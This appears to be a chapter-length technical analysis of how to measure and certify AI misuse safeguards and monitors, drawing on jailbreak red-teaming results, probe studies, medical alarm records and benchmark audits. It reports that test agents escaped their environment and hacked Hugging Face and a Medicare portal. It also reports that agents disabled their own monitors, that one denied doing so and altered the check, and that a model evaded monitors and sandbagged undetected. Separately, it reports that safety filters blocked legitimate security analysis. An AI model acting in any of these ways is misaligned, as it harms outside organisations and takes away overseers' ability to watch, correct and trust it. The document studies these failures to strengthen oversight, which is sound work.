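Anthropic chose 405 people from 800 applicants, and 183 of them actively took part over two months. Each tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions, with a reward of up to $15,000 per jailbreak. A language model graded each answer against a marking scheme drawn from an unprotected model's answers. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half the unprotected model's average.

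The participants submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. A stricter rule required answers to be as detailed as the unprotected model's. Under that rule, the best report answered five questions, and the best participant answered six across all of their reports. Four reports succeeded on the hardest question and more than 30 on the easiest, so a different choice of questions could have changed the result considerably.

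Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours attacking the prototype, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. If universal jailbreaks arrive at a constant rate, finding none in 3,242 hours, the low end of that interval, puts the rate below one per 1,100 hours with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to attackers like these participants and only to the prototype, which refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial service.

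A fault in the service made one report look at first like a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the answers correctly, but the service let through up to 128 more tokens after the flag. A test of the classifier alone would have missed this fault. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing safeguards both individually and in combination for this reason.

### Automated attacks and harmless requests

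The researchers then built classifiers that used less compute and refused fewer requests, this time for chemical weapons only. They chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false positives. They allowed the false-positive rate to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

The main test used 5,681 jailbreak attempts of types held out from training. Without classifiers, 86% succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding classifiers reduced this to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's announcement of the classifiers (2025), which describes the test set as 10,000 prompts. The model's own training therefore stopped 14% of the attempts, and the classifiers missed about 5% of the rest.

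All the attempts were versions of ten questions, so they may provide little more evidence than ten independent cases. Even ten cases without a miss would show only that the miss rate is below 26%. The test's precision lies between that and the narrow margin that 5,681 independent cases would give.

In a replay of prompts from the earlier red-teaming, 14% succeeded against the model alone, 2% with an input classifier and 0.5% with both classifiers. Most of the prompts failed even against a model with no safety training, so these percentages are not miss rates. Of the prompts that succeeded against the model alone, about 1 in 28 got past both classifiers. The output classifier stopped about three-quarters of what the input classifier let through, which is useful but far below the 98% or 99% that a designer might assume from multiplying two good recall figures.

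On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. Anthropic says the increase was not statistically significant, but 5,000 conversations are too few to show that it is negligible. At that rate, a service with 10 million conversations would refuse 38,000 more. The increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions. Running the classifiers increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

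### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats. All 339 got past the first question. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used a jailbreak that Anthropic judged to be borderline universal.

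If the challenge had ended after five days, Anthropic could have reported that no one had beaten the system. A report that a red team found no successful attack should therefore include the number of hours of testing.

The challenge was in some ways easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try it in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have updated them after the first success. But a real attacker may have more than a week.

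### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* replaces the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. In further testing, attacks had defeated the older design with answers that looked harmless on their own. The attacks also made the model less useful, reducing its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another.

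The exchange classifier cost more to run, so the researchers put a cheaper classifier in front of it and later replaced that with a probe. The probe computes a weighted sum of the main model's activations at each token. Training it is awkward because the label applies to the whole conversation, which may be harmless until its last paragraph. The researchers average the score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word does not trigger an alarm. They then weight the training error at token t by

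wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ/τ)

where zₜ is the averaged score and τ controls how strongly the weight favours high scores. In a harmful conversation, the early harmless passages have low scores and carry little weight, so the probe can learn to rate them as harmless. In a harmless conversation, a confident alarm gets a large weight and a heavy penalty.

In one test on about 7,000 recorded red-team exchanges, the researchers set the threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe, almost as low a rate as against a classifier that needs much more compute. Combining the probe with that classifier worked better than using either alone, and their scores were less correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers. This is encouraging for layered protection, but the correlation does not measure how many attacks both miss. The researchers also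 chose each pair's weighting using the same exchanges they tested it on, which slightly inflates the pair's measured performance.

In the final system, the probe escalates suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier. The verdict for these exchanges gives 55% of the weight to the probe's score and 45% to the classifier's. Red-teamers attacked this system and three earlier ones with eight questions. A jailbreak counted as serious if it produced answers to more than five of them with half the detail of an unprotected model's.

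| System | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Per 100,000 attempts | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

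The costs are relative to other safeguards, so the new system's 3.5% is a share of the older classifiers' cost, not the chat model's. If the older classifiers added about a quarter to the cost of the model, as in 2025, the new system adds less than 1%.

The improvement in robustness is less certain than the reduction in cost. The oldest system had 13 serious jailbreaks and the final system had one. If the two were equally easy to break, chance would give the final system one or none of those 14 jailbreaks about 15% of the time. Together, the three newer systems had 8 jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the oldest, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. The newer designs are therefore probably harder to break, though the researchers changed the questions and payments between tests, and the systems protected different models.

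Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,736 hours. Participants in the bounty programme also found none for the two-classifier sequence, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. A bounty programme alone may therefore be too weak a test.

The comparison gives no recall or precision. If 1 conversation in 100,000 were harmful, a system that refuses 0.05% of conversations would refuse 50 in every 100,000, of which at most one would be harmful. Its precision would be at most 2%, even with perfect recall.

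### Probes and long inputs

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested how well such probes work on inputs that differ from their training data. The researchers work at Google DeepMind, which now uses probes to protect Gemini. They studied requests for help with cyberattacks, which are harder to classify in one respect because attackers and defenders ask very similar questions.

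The researchers trained most of the probes on 3,175 examples. Nearly all of these were short, and only 41 were attacks spread over several turns. The tests included inputs close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens, with the attack placed among large amounts of ordinary code. The researchers also tested versions of Gemini prompted to classify each input. They set the probes' thresholds on separate data, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

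| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 0% |
| Attention probe also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
| Rolling-window probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
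| Highest-score probe | 9.5% | 0% | 20.9% | 38.5% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 41.8% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.6% | 0.7% |

An attention probe learns which tokens matter and gives them more weight. It missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of long ones, because a few suspicious sentences hardly affect an average over a million tokens. Prompted language models can fail in the same way. Flash Lite, the smallest version of Gemini in the test, missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of long ones, while the larger Flash performed well on long attacks.

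Taking the highest score instead of an average solves this problem but causes more false alarms on long inputs, which give the probe many more chances to produce a high score by accident. The highest-score probe in the table flagged 82% of long harmless inputs. The rolling-window probe averages over every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless inputs, without any long examples in its training. Adding long examples to the attention probe's training worked about as well but made training 22 times as expensive.

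No design did well on every test. The rolling-window probe still missed a quarter of the multi-turn attacks and over 40% of the attacks that another model had disguised. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the safeguard.

The classifiers are ranked by a single weighted error rate, which would make a poor performance standard. The attention probe misses nearly nine in ten long attacks, yet it ranks above Flash Lite with a weighted error of 3.5%, because false alarms on ordinary traffic dominate the weighting. Separate error limits for each kind of attack would have exposed this failure.

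Combining methods gave the best results on the weighted measure. When the probe passed the 8% of cases it was most uncertain about to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the error was lower than for either alone. Even a combination that cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash on every case had a lower error than Flash. However, the margins of error overlap.

Two probes of the same design can also perform differently. The researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the probe with the lowest error on their validation data. For one design, the median probe had a weighted test error of 7.6%, while the chosen probe had 4.5%. A certificate would therefore have to cover an individual probe, since retraining an approved design may produce a noticeably worse one.

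### What the counts can support

Safety integrity level 1 (SIL 1) requires a probability of failure on demand below 10%, and SIL 2 below 1%. The table gives 95% upper bounds on the miss rates, assuming all cases are independent and match real use.

| Safeguard and test | Cases | Missed | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers (2025), held-out jailbreaks | 5,681 | 4.4% | 4.9% |
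| Rolling-window probe, long attacks | 231 | 3.0% | 5.6% |
| Rolling-window probe, short attacks | 431 | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| Rolling-window probe, multi-turn attacks | 259 | 26.3% | 31% |
| Rolling-window probe, disguised attacks | 431 | 42.5% | 46% |

The case numbers for the probe are the ones that fit the published percentages. Kramár and colleagues list larger test sets for three of the four kinds, including 918 short attacks, but even with that many cases the bound for short attacks would be just above 10%.

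On these figures, the 2025 classifiers reach the SIL 1 failure rate, and the probe reaches it only for long attacks. None comes close to SIL 2, which requires a miss rate below 1%. Showing that rate takes at least 299 cases without a miss, so the test of 231 long attacks was too small to show it even if the probe had caught every one. The 5,681 jailbreak attempts would have been enough if they had covered hundreds of questions instead of ten and the classifiers had missed at most about 40 attempts instead of 250.

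Red-teaming of the 2026 system found one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts, a far lower rate of about 0.0005%. That would be better than even SIL 4 requires if each attempt were a demand as the standard defines it, but it is not. Most attempts are steps in one person's search for a jailbreak, and answers to fewer than six questions do not count as a serious jailbreak. Once the person finds a jailbreak, it may work every time.

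### The UK principles

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models and their safeguards, has proposed a step-by-step plan for such tests in *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. The plan consists of five principles. Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at the institute, follow it in their example safety case.

The developer first states what the safeguards must achieve, including who the attackers are and how they could cause harm. It then describes the safeguards. The third and fourth steps cover the evaluation, which in the example starts before release and continues while the model is in use. Finally, the developer explains why the evidence is sufficient.

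Like the offshore scheme, this plan starts from the accident and works towards the test. In the example, the developer also hires the red team, pays it well for successes and makes sure its members own no shares in the company, so that they have a reason to try hard. But the developer is still testing its own safeguards, which in offshore terms is assurance, not verification.

### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

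The safety case by Clymer and colleagues argues that an AI assistant does not raise the risk of large-scale harm above a set threshold. It has three main supports:

- the assistant can raise this risk only by helping novices along one known path;
- the risk on that path stays below the threshold while the safeguards work and the developer follows its procedures;
- the safeguards stay in place.

The calculation behind the claim about that path multiplies the number of attempts a year, a, by the harm from a success, D, and by the average chance of success:

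risk = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Safeguards reduce the risk by delaying the attacker. Suppose a novice with an unprotected assistant gets answers to Q harmful requests a day, and red-teaming shows that getting r requests past the safeguards takes E(r) extra days. With the safeguards, the novice reaches the same chance of success after r/Q + E(r) days instead of r/Q. The developer calculates the risk with the protected assistant and subtracts the risk without any assistant.

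Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is one attempt a year and that a novice needs answers to 100 requests for a 20% chance of success. With an unprotected assistant, this takes 20 days at five requests a day. Red-teamers need 40 extra days to get 100 requests past the safeguards, for a total of 60 days. Without an assistant, a novice needs 100 days for the same chance of success. Half of all novices persist for 20 days, 10% for 60 and 5% for 100.

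| Situation | Days needed | Share who persist | Expected successes a year | Increase due to the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 100 | 5% | 0.01 | – |
| Unprotected assistant | 20 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Protected assistant | 60 | 10% | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The safeguards cut the added risk to one-ninth. But if 20% of novices, rather than 10%, persisted for 60 days, the added risk would triple to 0.03. The share who persist is probably the weakest assumption in the safety case, because the estimate depends on a small number of unusually persistent people and red-teaming cannot check how many there are.

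The red-team results are also open to interpretation. The single serious jailbreak of Anthropic's 2026 system took its finder 30 hours, less than a working week, but all the red-teamers together spent 1,736 hours, or about 43 working weeks. The safeguards would barely delay a project that lasts months if every attacker were like the successful red-teamer, whereas most attackers would give up before finding a jailbreak if they were like the average participant. Clymer and colleagues account for this variation by using the full range of results across the red team, which helps only if the team is large enough to include some exceptional people.

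Sharma and colleagues made a simpler estimate, using a model they call illustrative. They treated a weapons project as a series of steps and, based on their best red-teamer's results, assumed a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If only detailed answers were useful and the steps were independent, the chance of getting through ten steps would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. However, the steps are unlikely to be independent, because a person who finds a jailbreak for one step can often reuse it for the next.

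Clymer and colleagues simulate what happens after someone releases a universal jailbreak to find out how fast the developer must respond. In their example, the risk takes three months to pass the threshold because novices need time to use the answers, so a developer who fixes problems within a month would be fast enough. But the simulation assumes that the jailbreak does not lead more people to attempt misuse. A widely publicised jailbreak could well do so, and the risk would then pass the threshold sooner.

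The imagined developer also retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on newly found jailbreaks. This is sensible protection, but every test result then describes an earlier version, and a certificate tied to one version would lapse within a day. A certifier would also have to approve the retraining process and require an automatic test of each new version before release.

Much of the remaining evidence in the safety case is expert judgement about whether the test requests are representative, whether there are other paths to harm, and whether the risk model's assumptions are cautious enough. Clymer and colleagues describe their risk model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but believe it is usually better than having no model.

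They also limit the approach to harms that take an attacker many requests over days or weeks. A weapons project may fit, but some cyberattacks would need only a few answers. For those attacks, a developer could not count on delaying the attacker or having a month to make repairs, and the miss rate for individual requests would matter most. In Google DeepMind's tests of cyberattack requests, even the best classifier missed about 8% of short, undisguised attacks.

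## Records from deployed classifiers and monitors

Testers know which of their cases are harmful because they wrote or selected them. Once a safeguard is in use, someone has to determine afterwards which cases were harmful, and for a chatbot this may never happen. Medicine has better records because hospitals observe patients for hours or days, so researchers can compare an alarm with what happened to the patient.

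### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, is a leading cause of death in American hospitals, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. The software alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals installed it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model against the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. These patients had 38,455 stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays (7%). According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%), although it raised alerts for 18% of all stays. About 6,900 stays therefore had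 an alert, and only about 840 of those involved sepsis.

Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan researchers measured 0.63, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

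The two sides had defined sepsis differently. Wong, Otles and colleagues applied diagnostic criteria from Medicare and the CDC, the US public health agency. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Staff may never bill for sepsis they don't recognise, and a model that also misses it will then seem to have made no mistake.

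The study could count the 1,709 misses because its labels did not depend on the alerts.

### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four groups of American hospitals. At each site they set the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, so that they could compare false alarms at a fixed detection rate.

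| Site | Threshold that catches 60% | AUC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out | Recall if those count as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% | 30% | 42% |
| Oregon | 29 | 0.85 | 26% | 15% | 51% |
| Emory | 37 | 0.90 | 25% | 10% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% | 20% | 48% |

The researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet. Epic advises against using scores from that period because they vary too much. Excluding these patients is fair when testing the model, but it makes patients seem better protected than they are. The last column, calculated from the others, counts them as missed, although some were probably so ill that staff didn't need an alarm.

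The thresholds differ too much for a standard to set one for all hospitals. A certificate would have to cover each hospital's locally adjusted model and threshold, and someone would have to test each combination.

The new version did better than the old one at every site. Part of the improvement may come from a closer match between the definitions of sepsis used in training and testing. Epic trained the new version on Sepsis-3, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, and Wong, Currey and colleagues also used Sepsis-3 for their labels. Their results fall around the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reported for the new version. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's earlier prediction tools, as a group, performed worse in use than Epic had reported, and that their performance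 varied widely.

The old model stayed in use after the Michigan study reported that it performed poorly. In August 2025, four years later, Epic said that more than 100 healthcare organisations still had it, while 95 had the new one.

The number of false alarms also depends on what researchers count. The sepsis software calculates a score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the new version had an AUC of 0.86 when the researchers counted each hospital stay once, and 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis. When they counted every score separately, the AUC was 0.62 and there were about 24 false alerts for each true one. A standard for a chatbot's classifier likewise has to define a demand as a message, a conversation or a user.

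### When the alarm affects the label

Under Sepsis-3, a patient has sepsis if organ function worsens around the time of a suspected infection. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted an infection as suspected if staff took a sample for culture and gave antibiotics. Their labels therefore miss any patient whose sepsis went untreated.

An alarm can also change the labels used to judge it. Suppose a false alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for someone with failing kidneys but no infection. The patient now meets the definition of sepsis, so the false alarm is recorded as correct. To check for this effect, Wong, Currey and colleagues compared the rate of sepsis before and after the hospitals switched models, and found no significant change. But the hospitals had used the old model's alerts before the switch, so both periods could contain the same distortion. Running both models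 without showing doctors the alerts would have been a better test, but the hospitals depended on the alerts.

A model can also become outdated because staff change how they work in response to it. The researchers call this a widely recognised problem with no standard solution. AI developers face a version of it if reviewers see a classifier's score before they label a conversation. Developers can avoid this by showing reviewers a mix of flagged and unflagged conversations and hiding the scores.

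A sudden change in patients is easier to notice than a change in staff. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) examined alerts before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Counting alerts requires no labels, so a hospital can do it daily. But a rise in alerts may mean more sepsis, more false alarms or both, and the hospital needs labels to tell which.

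### The Hugging Face intrusion

AI developers have no equivalent of medical patient records for learning which conversations or agent runs ended badly. Much of what they have published about deployed monitors comes from investigations of particular failures.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that protect its public products, to measure the models' full abilities. A security tool monitored the network for unusual activity. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but these had mainly covered its own programming work and not research runs, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

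The security tool raised an alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. Responders traced the activity to the test, and the staff on call advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, another alert led responders to discover that agents had gained administrator control of an internal system. The responders took the system offline and fixed the weaknesses they had found. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again. They broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

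According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it and announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI's staff did not investigate further until another alarm on 19 July. On 20 July they found that their agents held the credentials that Hugging Face knew an intruder had taken.

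The security tool would have passed a test that checked only whether it raised an alarm before the break-in, even though the decision that followed the first alarm let the agents continue. Access to the monitoring was another weakness, because a monitor isn't independent of an agent that can get its credentials. The agents could read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of its monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

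Hugging Face's security team tried to use leading AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but the models' safety filters blocked the work, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. These false positives would barely affect an average over all traffic. A standard could limit them by setting a separate false-positive rate for security staff or by requiring a quick way for those staff to get access.

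Afterwards, OpenAI began extending its reasoning monitors to all work in which a model can use tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the responders cannot establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the test continued unless someone saw a reason to stop it. OpenAI was also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

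OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have paged staff more than a day before the break-in, but the incident is no longer a fair test because OpenAI improved its detection of this kind of behaviour after studying it. Staff had also received two alerts without preventing the attack. A better test would send unannounced alerts and measure how often and how quickly someone stops the run.

### The Medicare portal

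The agent in the Medicare case had an ordinary research task about public spending on medicines. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent ran on an experimental model without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

OpenAI discovered the Medicare case only when the Hugging Face incident led it to review old runs. The review covered billions of runs, and OpenAI's security team had recorded the case by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. On 10 September OpenAI emailed an address for tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, saw the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September.

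| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | 19 June | 11–13 July |
| OpenAI learned of its agents' role | By 12 August | 20 July |
| Time from access to discovery | Up to 54 days | 9 days from the start |
| OpenAI told the affected organisation | 10 September | 20 July |
| How OpenAI found out | Review of old runs | Alarm about other activity, then matching credentials |

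The 30-minute goal runs from the moment a monitor picks up the activity, so it would not have shortened the 54 days unless a monitor had done so. A performance standard for a monitor should therefore measure the delay from the action itself. Testers can do this by planting known cases and recording when each alert arrives.

The early description of the incident was also unreliable. According to the email of 10 September, OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI said later that month that the model had retrieved some credentials. OpenAI has consistently said it found no evidence of access to patient records. It apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

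OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company would now notify affected parties immediately, even if it had only partial information. He said it was also reviewing tests back to November 2025 and would add monitoring while it trained new models. He supported mandatory reporting of breaches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). UK offshore operators already have a reporting duty of this kind for riser valves.

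### Monitors that agents switched off

On 20 October OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had weakened the monitoring of their own work, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). On 3 October an agent told not to send messages on the workplace chat applied the instruction to safety alerts too, and switched them off. Three days later, an agent copying code from another project removed its monitor, then told the programmer that it had not.

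In the October 3 case, the monitor kept running and stored its findings, but no alert reached the researcher, so a check that the software was running would have found nothing wrong. In the other case, the agent also changed the test that should have confirmed the monitor was present, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026). A proof test of a monitor is useful only if the monitored agent cannot edit it. Sending a known bad case through the live system from outside and checking that a person received the alert would have revealed both faults.

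OpenAI detected both cases on the day they happened. Neither got the highest severity rating, so neither triggered an automatic stop. OpenAI has since made its automatic reviewer stop any work that would disable monitoring, and it is developing a system to end jobs that lack the monitoring they need. OpenAI did not yet know whether the agents had followed their instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring.

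OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. To turn such cases into an availability figure, like the two days a year in the sample valve standard, a developer would need to know how long each gap lasted and how much work went unmonitored. If a monitor catches 95% of bad runs when it is on, but is off for 10% of runs, its overall recall is 85.5%. Improving the monitor to catch 99% when it is on would raise overall recall only to 89.1%.

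### A new model that was harder to monitor

A monitor can also become less effective without being changed, because the model it monitors is replaced. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. The system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes the decrease in monitorability as "substantial".

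These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, so they do not show how often it would do so in ordinary work. OpenAI found no sign that the model hid messages inside innocent-looking text. It also reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. Still, any recall figure measured on Sol no longer applied to Astra. A monitor's certificate therefore has to name the model it monitors and should lapse when the developer replaces that model.

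As further evidence in Astra's favour, OpenAI reported that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. Fewer flags can mean that a model behaves better or that the monitor misses more of its misbehaviour. If, hypothetically, a monitor caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and only 40% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags even if both models misbehaved equally often. OpenAI's separate tests of Astra's behaviour make weaker monitoring a less likely explanation, but the flag count alone cannot rule it out.

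OpenAI added monitoring to all external use of Astra that involves tools, which it says takes significant computing power. This closes a gap in coverage but doesn't restore recall on misbehaviour that leaves no trace in the model's reasoning or actions.

### Incidents that leave no entry

A missed incident produces no alert, so a record of alerts cannot show how many incidents were missed. Ten alerts could come from ten incidents and a perfect monitor, or from a thousand incidents and a monitor that catches 1% of them. Incidents may have occurred even if the record is empty. If a monitor has an independent 10% chance of catching each of 20 incidents, there is a 12% chance that it misses them all.

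The number of known incidents also depends on how hard people look for them. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents and introduced a new process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). A month later it disclosed four more, including two critical incidents that it had not discovered or disclosed until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). A developer that never reviewed its old runs would list fewer incidents and might look safer.

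Late discovery also makes the most recent months look better than they were. If two incidents happen each month and each takes 54 days to find, three or four are still undiscovered on any given day. A regulator that compares this month with last year should wait until reviewers have searched both periods equally thoroughly.

A second, independent search can give a rough estimate of how many incidents a monitor missed. Suppose a monitor flags 60 real incidents. Reviewers who do not know about the flags find 50, including 30 that the monitor had flagged. The monitor's estimated recall is 30/50, or 60%, with a 95% interval from about 45% to 74%. This implies a total of about 100 incidents, of which both searches missed about 20.

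This works only if incidents that are hard for the monitor to detect are no harder than others for the reviewers to detect. If both rely on a model's written reasoning, both will miss incidents that the reasoning does not mention. If there were another 100 such incidents, the two searches would give the same numbers, but the monitor's true recall would be 30%.

Reports from organisations that agents break into are more independent because they come from separate logs. Hugging Face noticed its intruder without OpenAI's help. Australia's government systems did not detect the Medicare breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

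## Audits of evaluation pipelines

An evaluation pipeline fails as a barrier when it passes a dangerous model. Dangerous models come up for release too rarely for a developer to estimate the failure rate from observed failures, so auditors have to examine how the pipeline works.

The dangerous error in a capability test, which measures what a model can do, is a score that is too low. A behaviour test measures what the model tends to do, such as whether it follows a restriction, so the dangerous error there is a result that looks too good.

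| Part of the pipeline | Purpose | How it can let a dangerous model through |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Represent the ability or behaviour in question | The instructions leave out something the model needs, or the model recognises a test and behaves better |
| Environment | Provides tools and contains the model's actions | A broken tool makes the model look weak, or an open connection lets it do harm during the test |
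| Effort to draw out ability | Brings out the model's best performance with good prompts, tools and enough attempts | Testers stop early and mistake their own lack of time for the model's lack of ability |
| Grader | Marks each attempt | It rejects correct solutions, or overlooks bad behaviour |
| Decision rule | Turns the marks into a decision | The threshold is vague, or someone chooses how to treat awkward results after seeing them |

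### Faulty tasks and graders

Some of the most detailed public audits concern coding and mathematics. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source programs. A model reads the description of a fault and writes a fix, and hidden tests determine whether the fix works. OpenAI chose the problems in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, after three experts had independently reviewed each one.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention.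 One set of tests required a function name that appeared nowhere in the description, so a correct fix that used another name failed.

The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the full set. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Some of that score probably came from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in its reasoning on one of them it referred to release notes that contained the missing detail. OpenAI probed three models from different companies, and all three could reproduce parts of some original fixes or descriptions. The audit covered only problems that o3 often failed, so it was good at finding tests that reject correct fixes but poor at finding tests that accept wrong ones.

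OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing its 731 public tasks. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents examined these more closely, and a researcher who read their findings judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of all 731). Human engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%. Nobody gave the 445 unflagged tasks the same scrutiny. If a tenth of them were also broken, the engineers' figure would rise to about 40%.

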